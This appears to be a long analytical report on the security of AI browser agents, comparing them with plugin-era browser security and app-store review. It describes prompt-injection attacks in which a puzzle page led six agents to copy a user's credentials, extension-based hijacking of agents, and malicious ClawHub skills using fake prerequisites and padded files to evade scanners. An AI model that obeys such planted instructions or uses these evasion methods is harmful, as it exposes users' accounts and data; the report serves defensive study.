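LayerX, a security firm, got six tools to give away a user's login credentials by presenting the theft as part of a game. The tools were Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. The user had to open a hostile page and ask the agent to solve the puzzle on it, which rewarded wrong answers. The last step sent the agent to a private code repository where the user was logged in, and all six copied the credentials from a harmless dummy file there.

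The model's tendency to treat a real account as part of a game is robustness debt. None of the six asked the user before copying data from a logged-in account, and that missing safeguard is design debt. LayerX argues that asking would have broken the attack, which seems right, since few people would expect a puzzle to require their work passwords.

LayerX reported the problem to five of the vendors in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026, then published its findings in June. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's patch failed and the other three vendors never replied (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). This account comes from a firm that sells a product to guard against such attacks (LayerX, *AI Browser Protection*). LayerX's report gives only a pass or fail for each tool, so it can't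 show whether some resisted better than others.

Forever Security instead attacked through browser extensions, the small add-ons that block ads or check spelling (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026). In each of five products, the part of the agent inside the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page belonging to the vendor. An extension isn't supposed to control the browser itself, but it can change web pages. The researchers' extension changed the trusted page and sent its own commands through it, using two permissions that many ordinary extensions have.

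The extension could control the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude. In Chrome, it could read files on the computer and turn on the camera and microphone. Comet was the most vulnerable because its agent had such broad powers that the extension could read any file and list the sites the user had visited.

The victim must already have installed the malicious extension, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. An extension that can change every page is dangerous even in an ordinary browser, but the agent made it more dangerous because a web page normally can't turn on a camera without permission or read arbitrary files from a disk.

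In Chrome and Edge, the faulty connection between page and agent was implementation debt, which Google and Microsoft removed with patches. Comet's access to every file was design debt, and it would also make any later flaw worse.

*Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a similar problem that lasted longer. In July the firm Manifold Security said that other extensions could still hijack Claude for Chrome, although it had alerted Anthropic several times. The bypass took six lines of code. If Manifold is right, Anthropic knew about the flaw and had not fixed it.

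### How the vendors responded

| Vendor | To Roesner and Kohlbrenner | To LayerX | To Forever Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Declined the report | Fixed the flaw | Not among the five products |
| Perplexity | No reply, or declined | Closed the report | Paid $7,000 |
| Anthropic | No reply | Tried a patch, which failed | Paid $600 |
| Google | Sent a thoughtful reply | Not among the six tools | Fixed Chrome in January 2026 and paid $7,000 |
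| Microsoft | Sent a thoughtful reply | Not among the six tools | Fixed Edge in July 2026 and paid $5,000 |

Brave also replied thoughtfully to the University of Washington researchers, but Firefox's maker didn't reply. The researchers wrote in their paper that Perplexity hadn't answered, but the university later said in a news release that Perplexity had declined the report.

OpenAI's two responses suggest a weakness in how vendors handle reports. It fixed a flaw after LayerX demonstrated a working theft, but rejected a report about the agent's access to other sites because the injection was incomplete. A vendor that acts only on complete attacks will tend to fix the trick it was shown and leave the excessive access in place. Someone else could then exploit that access with a new trick and may not report it.

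### What the safer browsers gave up

Firefox was the least risky browser in the University of Washington study and the most limited. Its agent could summarise a page, but it couldn't fill in a form or compare two tabs. Brave's and Microsoft's agents couldn't type into pages either. All three missed anything inside a frame, even one from the same site, so a summary might leave out a map or a comment section. These limits meant that a hostile page could mislead the user but had no direct way to act in the user's accounts.

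Stricter rules for a more capable agent also make it less useful. Trail of Bits proposes letting an agent send requests freely while its chat contains no outside material. Once the agent has read one site, it could send requests only to that site, and after reading a second, it could send none. This would stop nearly all the thefts described here, but it would also stop an agent that had compared fares on two airlines' sites from booking the cheaper one, which is the sort of job people want an agent for. In the short term, the firm suggests running the agent in a separate browser without the user's logins, though it admits that this removes much of the convenience. SOPGuard seems less restrictive than the first proposal and more convenient than the second, since the user can approve the booking with a click.

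None of these studies measured how many customers a vendor would lose by offering a safer agent. The vendors' choices suggest they think the number is large. Brave was working on an agent that could book a flight while it was warning about Comet. Gemini couldn't type into web pages when the University of Washington tests began, but Google added that ability during the study, and Chrome then met the conditions for the attack. Google has also described a system that limits the agent to sites related to its task, though Roesner and Kohlbrenner couldn't tell how it decides what is related or whether a hostile page could influence the decision.

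Microsoft also seems to have expanded what Edge's agent can do. Early in 2026 the agent couldn't act on a page, but Forever Security later controlled an agent in Edge. The researchers may instead have been testing different modes. In August, researchers at the security firm Zenity showed that an email, a calendar invitation or a link could make Copilot in Edge act against its user's interests, and that the same was true of Atlas, Comet, Claude and Gemini, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. Roesner blames competitive pressure for how quickly companies release these browsers. She has no inside knowledge of their decisions, but a vendor whose agent only summarises pages will find it hard not to let it do more when its rivals' agents can book flights.

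## How did browsers pay off the security debt of plugins?

Browser makers took almost nineteen years to clear a similar security debt, from a Microsoft memo in January 2002 to the end of Flash in December 2020. Software companies constantly patched plugins, but the lasting improvement came from confining the plugins and then removing them.

### What a plugin could do

A plugin was outside code that ran inside the browser and did something the browser couldn't do itself. The Java plugin ran small programs called applets, and Flash played animations, games and video. An ActiveX control was Windows software that Internet Explorer could download and run for a web page.

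Most other browsers connected to plugins through NPAPI, an interface Netscape designed in the 1990s. Chromium Blog's *The road to safer, more stable, and flashier Flash* (2012) describes it as a thin layer of glue between the browser and an ordinary program. A plugin therefore had much the same authority as any program the user started, and could read the user's files or install more software. The developer Matt Giuca warned that any such plugin "can completely take over your machine" (quoted in PhistucK, *Chrome for Linux planning to drop NPAPI support as soon as April*, 2014).

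If Flash had a bug in the code that read animation files, an attacker could put a malformed animation on a web page and use it to run a program with the visitor's full rights. Attracting visitors was cheap. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis put the price of a suitable domain at about $5, and recalled attracting a quarter of a million users for about $50 in an earlier study.

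The bug in such an attack is implementation debt, and the plugin's unnecessary access to the user's files is design debt. An AI browser's agent also has more access than it needs, though mostly to the user's online accounts.

### How plugins spread before browsers could confine them

In the browser wars of the 1990s, Netscape and Microsoft competed to have websites built for their own browsers. Netscape released a version with plugins and Java in 1996, and Microsoft added ActiveX to Internet Explorer that August. Plugins let outside companies add features without waiting for the browser makers. They first brought video and audio to a mass audience on the web, according to Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013). Each site that used Flash gave people a reason to install it, which gave other sites a reason to use it. Anderson describes the same kind of network effect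 in operating systems.

Many people never chose to install Internet Explorer or Flash, because Internet Explorer came with Windows and Windows XP included a copy of Flash. *Part 5* of a Microsoft guide (Andersen and Abella, 2004) lists preinstallation and installation while viewing a web page as two of the ways an add-on could get onto a computer.

Browsers of the time could do little to contain a plugin. Even in 2008, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 typically ran with all of the user's rights, so they had no more restricted environment in which to run one. On Windows Vista, Internet Explorer 7 had a protected mode that stopped the browser from changing the user's files, but an attacker could still read them.

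### Microsoft's repairs, 2002 to 2004

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo called "Trustworthy computing". He wrote that when they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security". His reason was largely commercial, because Microsoft was betting on .NET, its new platform for internet software, and people wouldn't use it if they didn't trust it.

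The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed Gates's memo and mocked it. Gates had cited a change to Outlook as a good example, and The Register replied that it took years of public humiliation to get Microsoft to make it. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) argued that Microsoft had to earn trust, and offered a guide to judging its progress.

Microsoft spent money on the promise. It planned to have 7,000 programmers stop development in February for security training, according to a New York Times report cited in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*. Some preparation also preceded the memo. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard recalls explaining security flaws to Gates for two hours in December 2001 and leaving him a book on writing secure code.

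The main result for browser users came in August 2004, 31 months after the memo, when Microsoft released Windows XP Service Pack 2. Internet Explorer now blocked ActiveX controls by default if they lacked a valid digital signature, which identifies the publisher. Users could still install a blocked control from a bar at the top of the page. They could also permanently block a publisher, and a new screen listed their add-ons, including some that had been very hard to detect. Andersen and Abella give the example of an add-on that secretly reports every page a person visits. Finding and removing such an add-on had previously taken special software and considerable expertise.

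The service pack reduced the number of controls that ran, but a signed control could do as much as before. A signature shows who made a program, which is little help if an honest company made it badly. Many people also couldn't get the update, because Microsoft wasn't offering it for versions of Windows other than XP (Kaminski, 2004, *IE for WinXP SP2 Explained*).

### Chrome's process isolation, 2008 to 2012

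Google launched Chrome in September 2008, having designed it on the assumption that attackers would sometimes succeed. The browser was split into two parts. The rendering engine read web pages, so it was the part most likely to encounter hostile content, and it ran in a sandbox that gave it very few rights on the computer. To get a file or a network connection, it had to go through the second part, the "browser kernel", which checked each request.

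Barth and colleagues tested the idea on flaws that Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple had patched in their browsers over the previous year. Of the 54 that let an attacker run any code they liked, 38 (about 70%) would have been in code that Chrome runs inside its sandbox.

Chrome ran plugins outside its sandbox. It gave each one its own process, so a crash in Flash didn't take down the browser, but the process still had the user's full rights. Google made this exception because existing plugins were written to run without restrictions, and some might have stopped working or updating inside a sandbox. Users could turn on an experimental option to confine them, but few people would have heard of it. Google wrote in the Chromium Blog post *A new approach to browser security* (2008) that it expected to work with plugin makers on a secure sandbox "in the near future".

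Chrome took almost four years to give Flash on Windows a sandbox as strong as its own. Google began working with Adobe, by then the owner of Flash, in 2010, according to the Chrome Blog (2012). A sandboxed Flash reached Chrome's stable version in March 2011, as Computerwoche's *Google builds stronger Flash sandbox in Chrome* reports, but the stronger sandbox arrived on Windows only in August 2012. The old plugin interface stood in the way, so engineers had to move Flash to a new one. Flash crashes fell by about 20%, and more than 100 million Chrome users on Windows XP got a sandboxed Flash for the first time.

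### From click-to-play to removal, 2013 to 2020

Browsers next stopped plugins from starting automatically. With click-to-play, a page shows an empty box in place of the plugin until the user clicks it, so a hostile page can't silently attack a plugin the user has forgotten about. By September 2013 Mozilla was planning this for every plugin except the current version of Flash. Google announced that Chrome would block NPAPI plugins by default from January 2014 and drop the interface altogether, probably before the end of that year.

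Google temporarily exempted the most popular plugins. It chose them based only on usage, according to Chromium's guide for developers. This kept complaints down, but the most popular plugins also created the most exposure. Java was popular enough to be exempted, but Google was already blocking it for security reasons and continued to.

Chrome removed NPAPI later than planned. *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (Schuh, 2014) scheduled the exemptions to end in January 2015 and the interface to be turned off by default in April. Companies and advanced users could turn it back on until September, when Chrome 45 removed it permanently. 404 Tech Support (2015) told people who still needed Java to use a different browser.

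None of this affected Flash in Chrome, because it no longer used the old interface. In July 2017 Adobe announced that it would stop supporting Flash at the end of 2020, which gave websites almost three and a half years to replace it. Support ended on 31 December 2020, and from 12 January 2021 recent versions of the player blocked all Flash content. A separate edition is still available in mainland China and received an update as recently as June 2026.

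### What the vulnerability counts can and can't show

Flash's security looked worst just before Flash declined. Wccftech's *Flash Player Survived 2015 with Over 300 Bug Fixes* cites 316 fixes in 2015, or about 26 a month, up from about 12 a month in 2014. Dark Reading's *Adobe's Move to Kill Flash Is Good for Security* gives 266 published flaws for 2016, and Recorded Future, a security company, gives 63 for 2017. McAfee counted the Flash flaws with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Recorded Future also ranked the flaws that criminals used most in phishing and in exploit kits (ready-made packages of attacks).

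| Year | Flash flaws fixed or published | Severe flaws, by McAfee's count | Flash flaws among the ten most exploited, by Recorded Future's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 316 | 294 | 8 |
| 2016 | 266 | 224 | 6 |
| 2017 | 63 | 60 | 3 |

A count of published flaws depends heavily on how hard people look. Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, had reported a third of Flash's vulnerabilities herself (Silvanovich, 2016, *The Year In Flash*). If she had spent those months on another product, Flash would have looked safer even though more of its flaws would have gone unfixed. The rate at which she found bugs may be better evidence of Flash's security. *Black Hat* (Internet News, 2016) reports that she told a conference in August 2016 that she used to find a bug a day in Flash and now found about one a week. So Flash may have been getting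 more secure while its published record was still terrible.

Comparisons between products are even less reliable. Barth and colleagues point out that a single official entry for Firefox could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs, while makers of closed-source browsers didn't have to publish the flaws they found themselves.

Most flaws are also never used in a known attack. *Adobe Flash Player Vulnerabilities* lists 1,084 flaws published since 2006, and 36 of them (about 3%) are in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. The true share is probably higher, because the government only started the catalogue in 2021, after Flash was discontinued.

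Records of attacks come closer to measuring harm, and they show a shift from Java to Flash. Java applets made up almost half of the malicious objects that Microsoft detected on web pages in some quarters of 2014, but a negligible share by the end of 2015 (Microsoft, 2016). Flash's share ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% during 2015. The Register (2016) reported that the security company NTT found the same shift among the ten flaws that exploit kits targeted most. In 2013, eight were in Java and one was in Flash, but in 2015 all ten were in Flash.

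These are shares, so they show which plugins attackers targeted but not whether attacks fell overall. Flash's share would have reached 99% even if attacks on it had stayed level while those on Java disappeared.

Counts of zero-days, flaws that attackers know about before the vendor has a fix, also miss the attacks that went unnoticed. Symantec's *A New Zero-Day Vulnerability Discovered Every Week in 2015* counted 54 that year. Ten were in Flash, including four of the five that attackers exploited most. Project Zero's list has 28 for the same year. Stone (2020), who worked on that list, warned that it covers only detected exploits and that the detection rate is unknown.

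### Patching, confinement and removal

Patches reduced implementation debt one bug at a time, and only for people who installed them. Adobe said in 2013 that more than 400 million of over a billion computers updated to a new version of Flash within six weeks. That was fast for the time, but roughly 600 million machines were still on an older version. If the update fixed a serious flaw, those machines alone would have been exposed for about 25 billion machine-days over the six weeks.

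Confinement reduced the design debt, and it could protect against bugs nobody had found. Before Chrome's launch, Google discovered that its rendering engine would let a hostile page request files from the user's disk and data from other websites. The browser kernel already blocked the file requests, although nobody had designed it with this flaw in mind. It did not block the requests to other websites.

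Chrome's original sandbox protected the computer much better than it protected the user's accounts. An attacker who took over the rendering engine could steal the cookies for every site the user was logged in to. Google accepted this because stricter separation would have broken existing websites. Chrome did not start keeping different sites in separate processes by default until 2018. An agent that runs in a virtual machine has the same weakness, because most of what a thief would want is in the user's mailbox and bank account.

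Browsers that removed a plugin ended the risk from it, but attackers moved from Java to Flash and then, as Flash declined, to Microsoft's products. Those products accounted for seven of the ten most exploited flaws in Recorded Future's ranking for 2017. Removal also broke things people liked. *Caught in the Game* (2023), a history of browser games, cites a preservation project that lists more than 100,000 games made in Flash.

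### Why browser makers could remove plugins

By the time browsers dropped plugins, most websites no longer needed them. HTML5, a newer set of web standards, let the browser itself play video and run games. This removed design debt with unusually little disruption, since a site could offer the same video without giving outside code free access to the visitor's computer.

Apple gave websites a strong reason to switch from Flash. The iPhone never supported it, and in April 2010 Steve Jobs published an open letter that blamed Flash's closed code, poor security and heavy demands on the processor. Jobs also didn't want another company's software standing between Apple and the developers who wrote for its phones. A site that used only Flash couldn't reach iPhone users, so it missed more potential visitors each year as the phones spread.

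Chrome's figures show how far use had fallen before Google removed the old interface. They give the share of Chrome users who launched each plugin in a month:

| Plugin | September 2013 | October 2014 | Share of its users lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Unity | 9.1% | 1.9% | 79% |
| Java | 8.9% | 3.7% | 58% |
| Facebook Video | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Silverlight | 15% | 11% | 27% |
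| Google Talk | 8.7% | 7% | 20% |

Google caused some of this decline. Developers had little reason to keep using the interface after Google announced its end, and in July 2014 Google made its block on plugins harder to bypass. But Google couldn't have forced the change in 2008. In 2012, 99.9% of Chrome users still relied on Flash, and a browser that didn't run it would have lost them to a competitor.

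Websites that depended on plugins slowed nearly every repair. Before Service Pack 2 came out, Naraine (2004) reported in *XP SP2* that sites using ActiveX controls, downloads or pop-up windows would probably have to change their code, and Microsoft gave site owners instructions in *Fine-Tune Your Web Site for Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004). Chrome had its override because some companies ran important internal systems on plugins. Around 2016, Flash still powered 24 of the 25 most popular games on Facebook.

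Researchers had proposed stricter browsers before Chrome, but compatibility problems held those back too. Tahoma put each site in its own virtual machine, but a site's owner had to publish a special file to take part. SubOS isolated pages so thoroughly that many websites stopped working. Barth and colleagues explained that Chrome's separation was weaker because a browser is "only as useful as the sites that it can render".

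### How far the comparison holds for agents

Vendors can repair an agent much faster than Adobe could repair Flash. Muse and Dots run mainly on their makers' servers, so a fix there reaches all users without them having to do anything. Even in the Muse app for Mac, Meta closed a serious hole within a day. The advantage is smaller for an agent like OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). With central hosting, a vendor's mistake can also reach every user at once.

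A vendor that hosts an agent can also watch for attacks. Adobe normally couldn't see a hostile page attacking someone's copy of Flash, but a company running 300 agents has a fair chance of noticing if the same strange email makes them all try to forward tax documents. But this monitoring means looking at what people's agents do, which is often private. Meta plans to restrict its own access to data in Muse's virtual machines, which could make attacks harder to spot.

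Also, few websites depend on agents so far. Hardly any would stop working if Muse had narrower permissions, whereas thousands would have broken without ActiveX in 2004. A redesign would therefore be less disruptive now than after shops build their checkouts around agents, as Meta hopes they will.

Google could drop Java and pressure Adobe because neither plugin was its own product. AI browsers are in a harder position, because the company that would have to switch off the agent is usually the one trying to sell it. Google did retire its own plugins for Talk and Earth, but it had other ways of offering those services. Outsiders have some power over agents, since a mail provider could refuse to issue broad access tokens and a phone maker could keep an agent out of its app store.

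Agents also have no obvious equivalent to HTML5. Video players never needed access to users' files, so viewers lost nothing when browsers took that access away. But an agent that answers mail has to read and send it. Vendors could remove the permissions it doesn't need as cleanly as browsers removed plugins, such as permission to permanently delete messages when the user only wanted newsletters filed. The agent needs the rest of its access to do what people installed it for.

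### Are agents in their "Windows 95 era"?

The software engineer Steve Newman made a gloomier comparison, to Windows 95, in Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, written soon after the Black Hat conference of August 2025. Windows 95 had to remain compatible with software from the early 1980s, so it let any program do almost anything to any file. Developers and virus writers both relied on this freedom. Microsoft and the antivirus companies blocked one trick at a time. When antivirus programs began to look for files that had suddenly grown longer, the Chernobyl virus hid in the unused gaps inside files. By one estimate, it infected 60 million computers.

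Microsoft never fixed Windows 95. It spent years moving people to the separate Windows NT line, until Windows XP became common in the 2000s.

Newman thinks agents are insecure for the same reason, that they are useful because they can do nearly anything. At Black Hat, researchers had shown 14 attacks on assistants built on Google's Gemini, using text planted in emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. Newman thinks agents are also worse off in one way. Secure operating systems were a mature science by 1995, so Microsoft only had to move its customers onto one, but he writes that nobody knows how to build a secure version of AI "even in principle". He acknowledges some good work on safer agents, but says that each method either restricts the agent severely or makes attacks harder without preventing them.

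He is still right about the model, because no training method guarantees that it will ignore a stranger's instructions. In 2026, hand-written prompt injections made ChatGPT Atlas leak data in most of its SOPBench runs.

His argument is weaker when applied to the whole product. Adobe never rid Flash of serious bugs, but browser makers reduced the danger by limiting what a hijacked plugin could reach. Similarly, CaMeL and SOPGuard limit what a fooled model can do with the user's data, without anyone having to solve prompt injection first. SOPGuard's occasional requests for approval are a much milder restriction than Newman had in mind.

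The barriers themselves need to be secure. NebuSec got through Muse's barriers using ordinary flaws in a browser and the Linux kernel. Vendors know how to fix such flaws, so this part of the problem is more like the security problems of the plugin era than Newman's unsolved problem.

Windows 95 also shows that a secure design can exist for years before most people use it. Windows NT went on sale in 1993, two years before Windows 95, but most home users didn't get its protections until XP because their programs and games needed the old system. Agent vendors could similarly delay adopting designs like CaMeL if customers prefer an agent that never refuses a task.

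Newman expected criminals to take some time to start attacking agents, since viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years after the first personal computers. He knew of no real attacks on agents when he wrote. No criminals are known to have exploited the flaws found in Muse either, though it now has the kind of large audience that made Windows 95 worth attacking.

Chrome's designers found a way to restrict file uploads without annoying people. A website can upload a file only after the user has picked it in the browser's own file window, so picking the file also gives permission and no extra warning is needed. An agent could treat a request to "send this to Maria" the same way, with a check outside the model that allows mail only to Maria. That wouldn't help someone who wants an agent to answer every new customer overnight, because the user can't name those people in advance.

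## What can app-store review catch in an AI agent?

App-store review can establish who published an agent and catch malicious code in the app itself. It reveals much less about how the agent behaves, because the model runs on the vendor's servers, changes after approval and acts on emails and web pages that no reviewer has seen.

### How stores review an app

An app store first checks the developer's identity. Google argues that putting a real identity behind every app makes it harder for people who cause harm to come back anonymously. The check won't show whether a particular app is harmful, such as a torch app that asks for the user's contacts.

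Automated scanners compare the app with known malware and look for suspicious behaviour. Google runs more than 10,000 checks on every app it publishes on Google Play, and repeats checks later. A person may also try the app. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions reviewed that year, or about 25,000 a day, so reviewers can't spend long on most of them.

A reviewer could reasonably ask why a torch app needs access to the user's contacts. Google says it stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data in 2025. If the torch app is approved anyway, the phone still confines it to a sandbox, where it can't read other apps' files and has to ask the user before opening the contacts. Extensions in the Chrome Web Store often have looser limits, since many can read and change every page the user visits. Forever Security's test extension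 used that kind of access to take over browser agents.

A store can also remove an app after release, though by then some people have installed it.

### Why rejections don't measure security

| 2025 | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before release | 2,093,244 submissions | More than 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | More than 80,000 |
| Apps removed after release | 166,899 | No figure given |

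Google's report covers Play and Android but not the Chrome Web Store, which Google also runs.

Many of Apple's rejections had little to do with security. Apple cited its "performance" rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished apps, in 1,354,418 cases and its safety rules in only 151,159. It later approved 387,087 of the rejected submissions. Its removals included 72,271 apps in a clean-up of outdated software and 90,608 for fraud.

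Even a count of only the malicious apps rejected would be hard to interpret, because it could fall either when fewer are submitted or when review misses more of them. Google Play blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025, while the number of developers it banned fell from 158,000 to 80,000. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* presents the decline as a sign that fewer malicious apps are reaching review. But if a store received 1,000 malicious apps one year and caught 900, then received 800 the next year and caught 600, its rejections would fall by a third while the number getting through doubled.

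Outside researchers can estimate what gets through app-store review. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) studied about 12 million Android devices and found that Google Play accounted for 87% of app installs and 67% of unwanted ones. An install from Play was less than a third as likely to be unwanted as one from elsewhere, but Play was still the largest source of unwanted apps because so many people used it. The Chrome Web Store's record looks worse, since *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that extensions containing malware had stayed there for an average of 380 days.

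### How approved apps came to carry hidden code

In September 2015, researchers discovered that Apple had approved many infected apps from honest developers. The developers, mostly in China, had downloaded Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, from file-sharing sites because Apple's servers were slow. Somebody had altered those copies to add hidden code to every app built with them. The code, known as XcodeGhost, sent details about the phone to the attackers' server and could receive commands.

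WeChat was among the apps infected with the XcodeGhost malware. According to Apple emails made public in 2021 during its lawsuit with Epic Games, the malware affected about 128 million people and more than 2,500 apps. Checking the developers' identities couldn't have caught it, because they were who they said they were. The sandbox limited the damage, since the hidden code had no more access than the app that carried it.

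Dishonest developers can also alter an app after it is approved. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) describes puzzle and calculator apps that their makers changed in this way to commit fraud. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for such changes in 2025. It also rejected more than 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features, so review catches some deceptive apps before release.

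Apple's guidelines and Chrome's current extension rules limit software's ability to download new code that changes what it does. This closes an obvious way around review, but an agent on a remote server has little need to download code to the phone, because the vendor can replace the model without changing the app.

### What Apple's approval of Muse established

Muse reached number one on the US App Store within two weeks of its launch (Dominguez, 2026, *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1*). It was still at the top on 2 October, when Polat (2026) tried to explain its appeal in *What Meta Got Right With Muse*. The chart ranks apps by popularity, not by how well they resist attack.

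Apple's approval covered the iPhone app, which is mainly a way of reaching the user's virtual machine.

| Part of review | What it can establish about Muse | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | Meta published the app | Who wrote the emails and pages Muse reads |
| Automated scanning | Whether the app contains known malware | Flaws in the software on Meta's servers |
| Human review | Whether the app works during a short trial | How often the agent obeys a hostile email |
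| Permission limits | Which phone data the app may request | What its mailbox token allows |
| Sandboxing | The app can't freely read other apps' files | What the agent does in connected accounts |
| Removal | Apple can stop new iPhone downloads | Muse on the web, in WhatsApp and in existing accounts |

The agent can also change itself. Sheasha describes Muse as an agent that "builds its own tools, and edits itself". Two users with the same approved app could therefore have agents that behave differently after a month, even if Meta has changed nothing.

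A reviewer who shared a test conversation might have noticed the flaw in Muse's links but could not have found NebuSec's attack on the virtual machine just by trying the iPhone app.

The Mac flaw involved what Columbus describes as an undocumented setting, which is the sort of thing Apple says it rejects. But Meta offers the Mac app on its own website. For software distributed that way, Apple scans for malware and doesn't carry out a full App Store review.

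### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw users can extend their agent with "skills", which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a job such as following share prices. The agent carries out those instructions with its own access to the user's files and accounts. ClawHub, the main store for OpenClaw skills, checked very little in early 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that publishing a skill required only one text file and an account more than a week old.

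The security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes how the campaign used professional-looking pages that told users to install a "prerequisite", often by copying a command from another website. On a Mac, the command installed Atomic Stealer, which steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

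By 5 February, the security firm Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Verifying publishers' identities or limiting how many skills a new account could publish would have slowed this campaign considerably.

Counts of malicious skills depend on where and when researchers looked and how much proof they required. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 on ClawHub by hand, but its researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined a much larger collection. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven skill stores and manually checked the 620 results, more than a third of which were false alarms. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) used ClawHub's own automated verdicts from 31 May.

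| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 8% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | About 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

Koi's percentages are high partly because it scanned one store during one large campaign. Koi also sells protection against malicious add-ons. ClawHub had deleted many of the early skills before the May count. None of these counts measures how many people lost passwords or money.

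Skills can also be dangerous because their authors were careless. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found 283 with critical flaws that exposed credentials, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*. A check for malicious intent would miss many of these flaws.

### What the new scanners missed

On 9 February, Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* that ClawHub had added scanning by VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus and reputation checkers.

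According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each skill into a single file and computes a fingerprint of it. If VirusTotal has already analysed a file with that fingerprint, ClawHub uses the existing result. Otherwise, it uploads the skill to VirusTotal. A Google Gemini model then summarises what the skill's instructions and scripts do. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model classifies as benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily, which could catch one that turns malicious after approval.

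OpenClaw acknowledged that a clean scan doesn't prove a skill is safe, because a harmful instruction in ordinary English won't match a virus signature. Most attacks exploited this gap. *MalSkillBench* (2026) finds a fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious ClawHub skills (86.3%). The malware is often hosted on another website, so the skill doesn't have to contain a malicious program, and the attacker can replace the malware without changing the approved skill.

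Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful or deceptive skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May. Two of them, published on 17 May, used the same fake prerequisite as the February campaign. ClawHub had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third hid its malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, since many scanners skip very large files. Another security firm had publicly identified it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

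The other two tried to make money from the agent's behaviour. One presented itself as a financial adviser. Every time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website, with instructions to use the publisher's paid referral links, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time without submitting anything for review. The other pooled users' cryptocurrency in a scheme to profit from launching a new token. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

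Five skills is few for a store of that size, but Unit 42 doesn't claim its list is complete. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three stores that claimed to run security checks, including ClawHub. Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product, so Koi and Unit 42 share a commercial interest in the problem.

On 1 June, ClawHub announced another scanner, made by NVIDIA. Koc and colleagues compared it with VirusTotal and a simpler program that searches for dangerous patterns. All three flagged only 468 of 67,453 skills in common, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub considered malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and NVIDIA's scanner flagged 14.

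NVIDIA's scanner examines the permissions a skill requests and the instructions it gives, so it is better suited to finding dangerous permissions than malware. Only about 10% of the skills contained code files. The comparison can't show which scanner is most accurate, because ClawHub bases its verdict partly on the scanners' results. Several of the researchers work for OpenClaw's foundation or NVIDIA, though the findings don't make either organization look good.

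Having a person read all 67,453 skills at 20 minutes each would take about 22,500 hours, or eleven years of full-time work. Apple or Meta could easily pay for that, but it would be a large expense for an open-source project whose store is free to use.

### Rules for ChatGPT plugins and agent connectors

OpenAI began accepting ChatGPT apps for review on 17 December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Its current rules address several weaknesses in ClawHub's original system. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers to be verified and to provide a demo account for reviewers if the plugin needs a login. They also ban plugins from collecting passwords or payment card data. OpenAI scans skills automatically and may remove an approved plugin that breaks the rules.

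Developers must list each action as a separate tool, so they can't hide a dangerous action behind a general command that runs anything. They must also label whether a tool only reads data, whether it might act irreversibly, and whether it reaches public or open-ended destinations. A tool that sends email should carry a warning label because nobody can reliably unsend a message. OpenAI notes that these labels inform its safeguards but don't replace permission checks, which are still needed because a dishonest developer could mislabel a tool.

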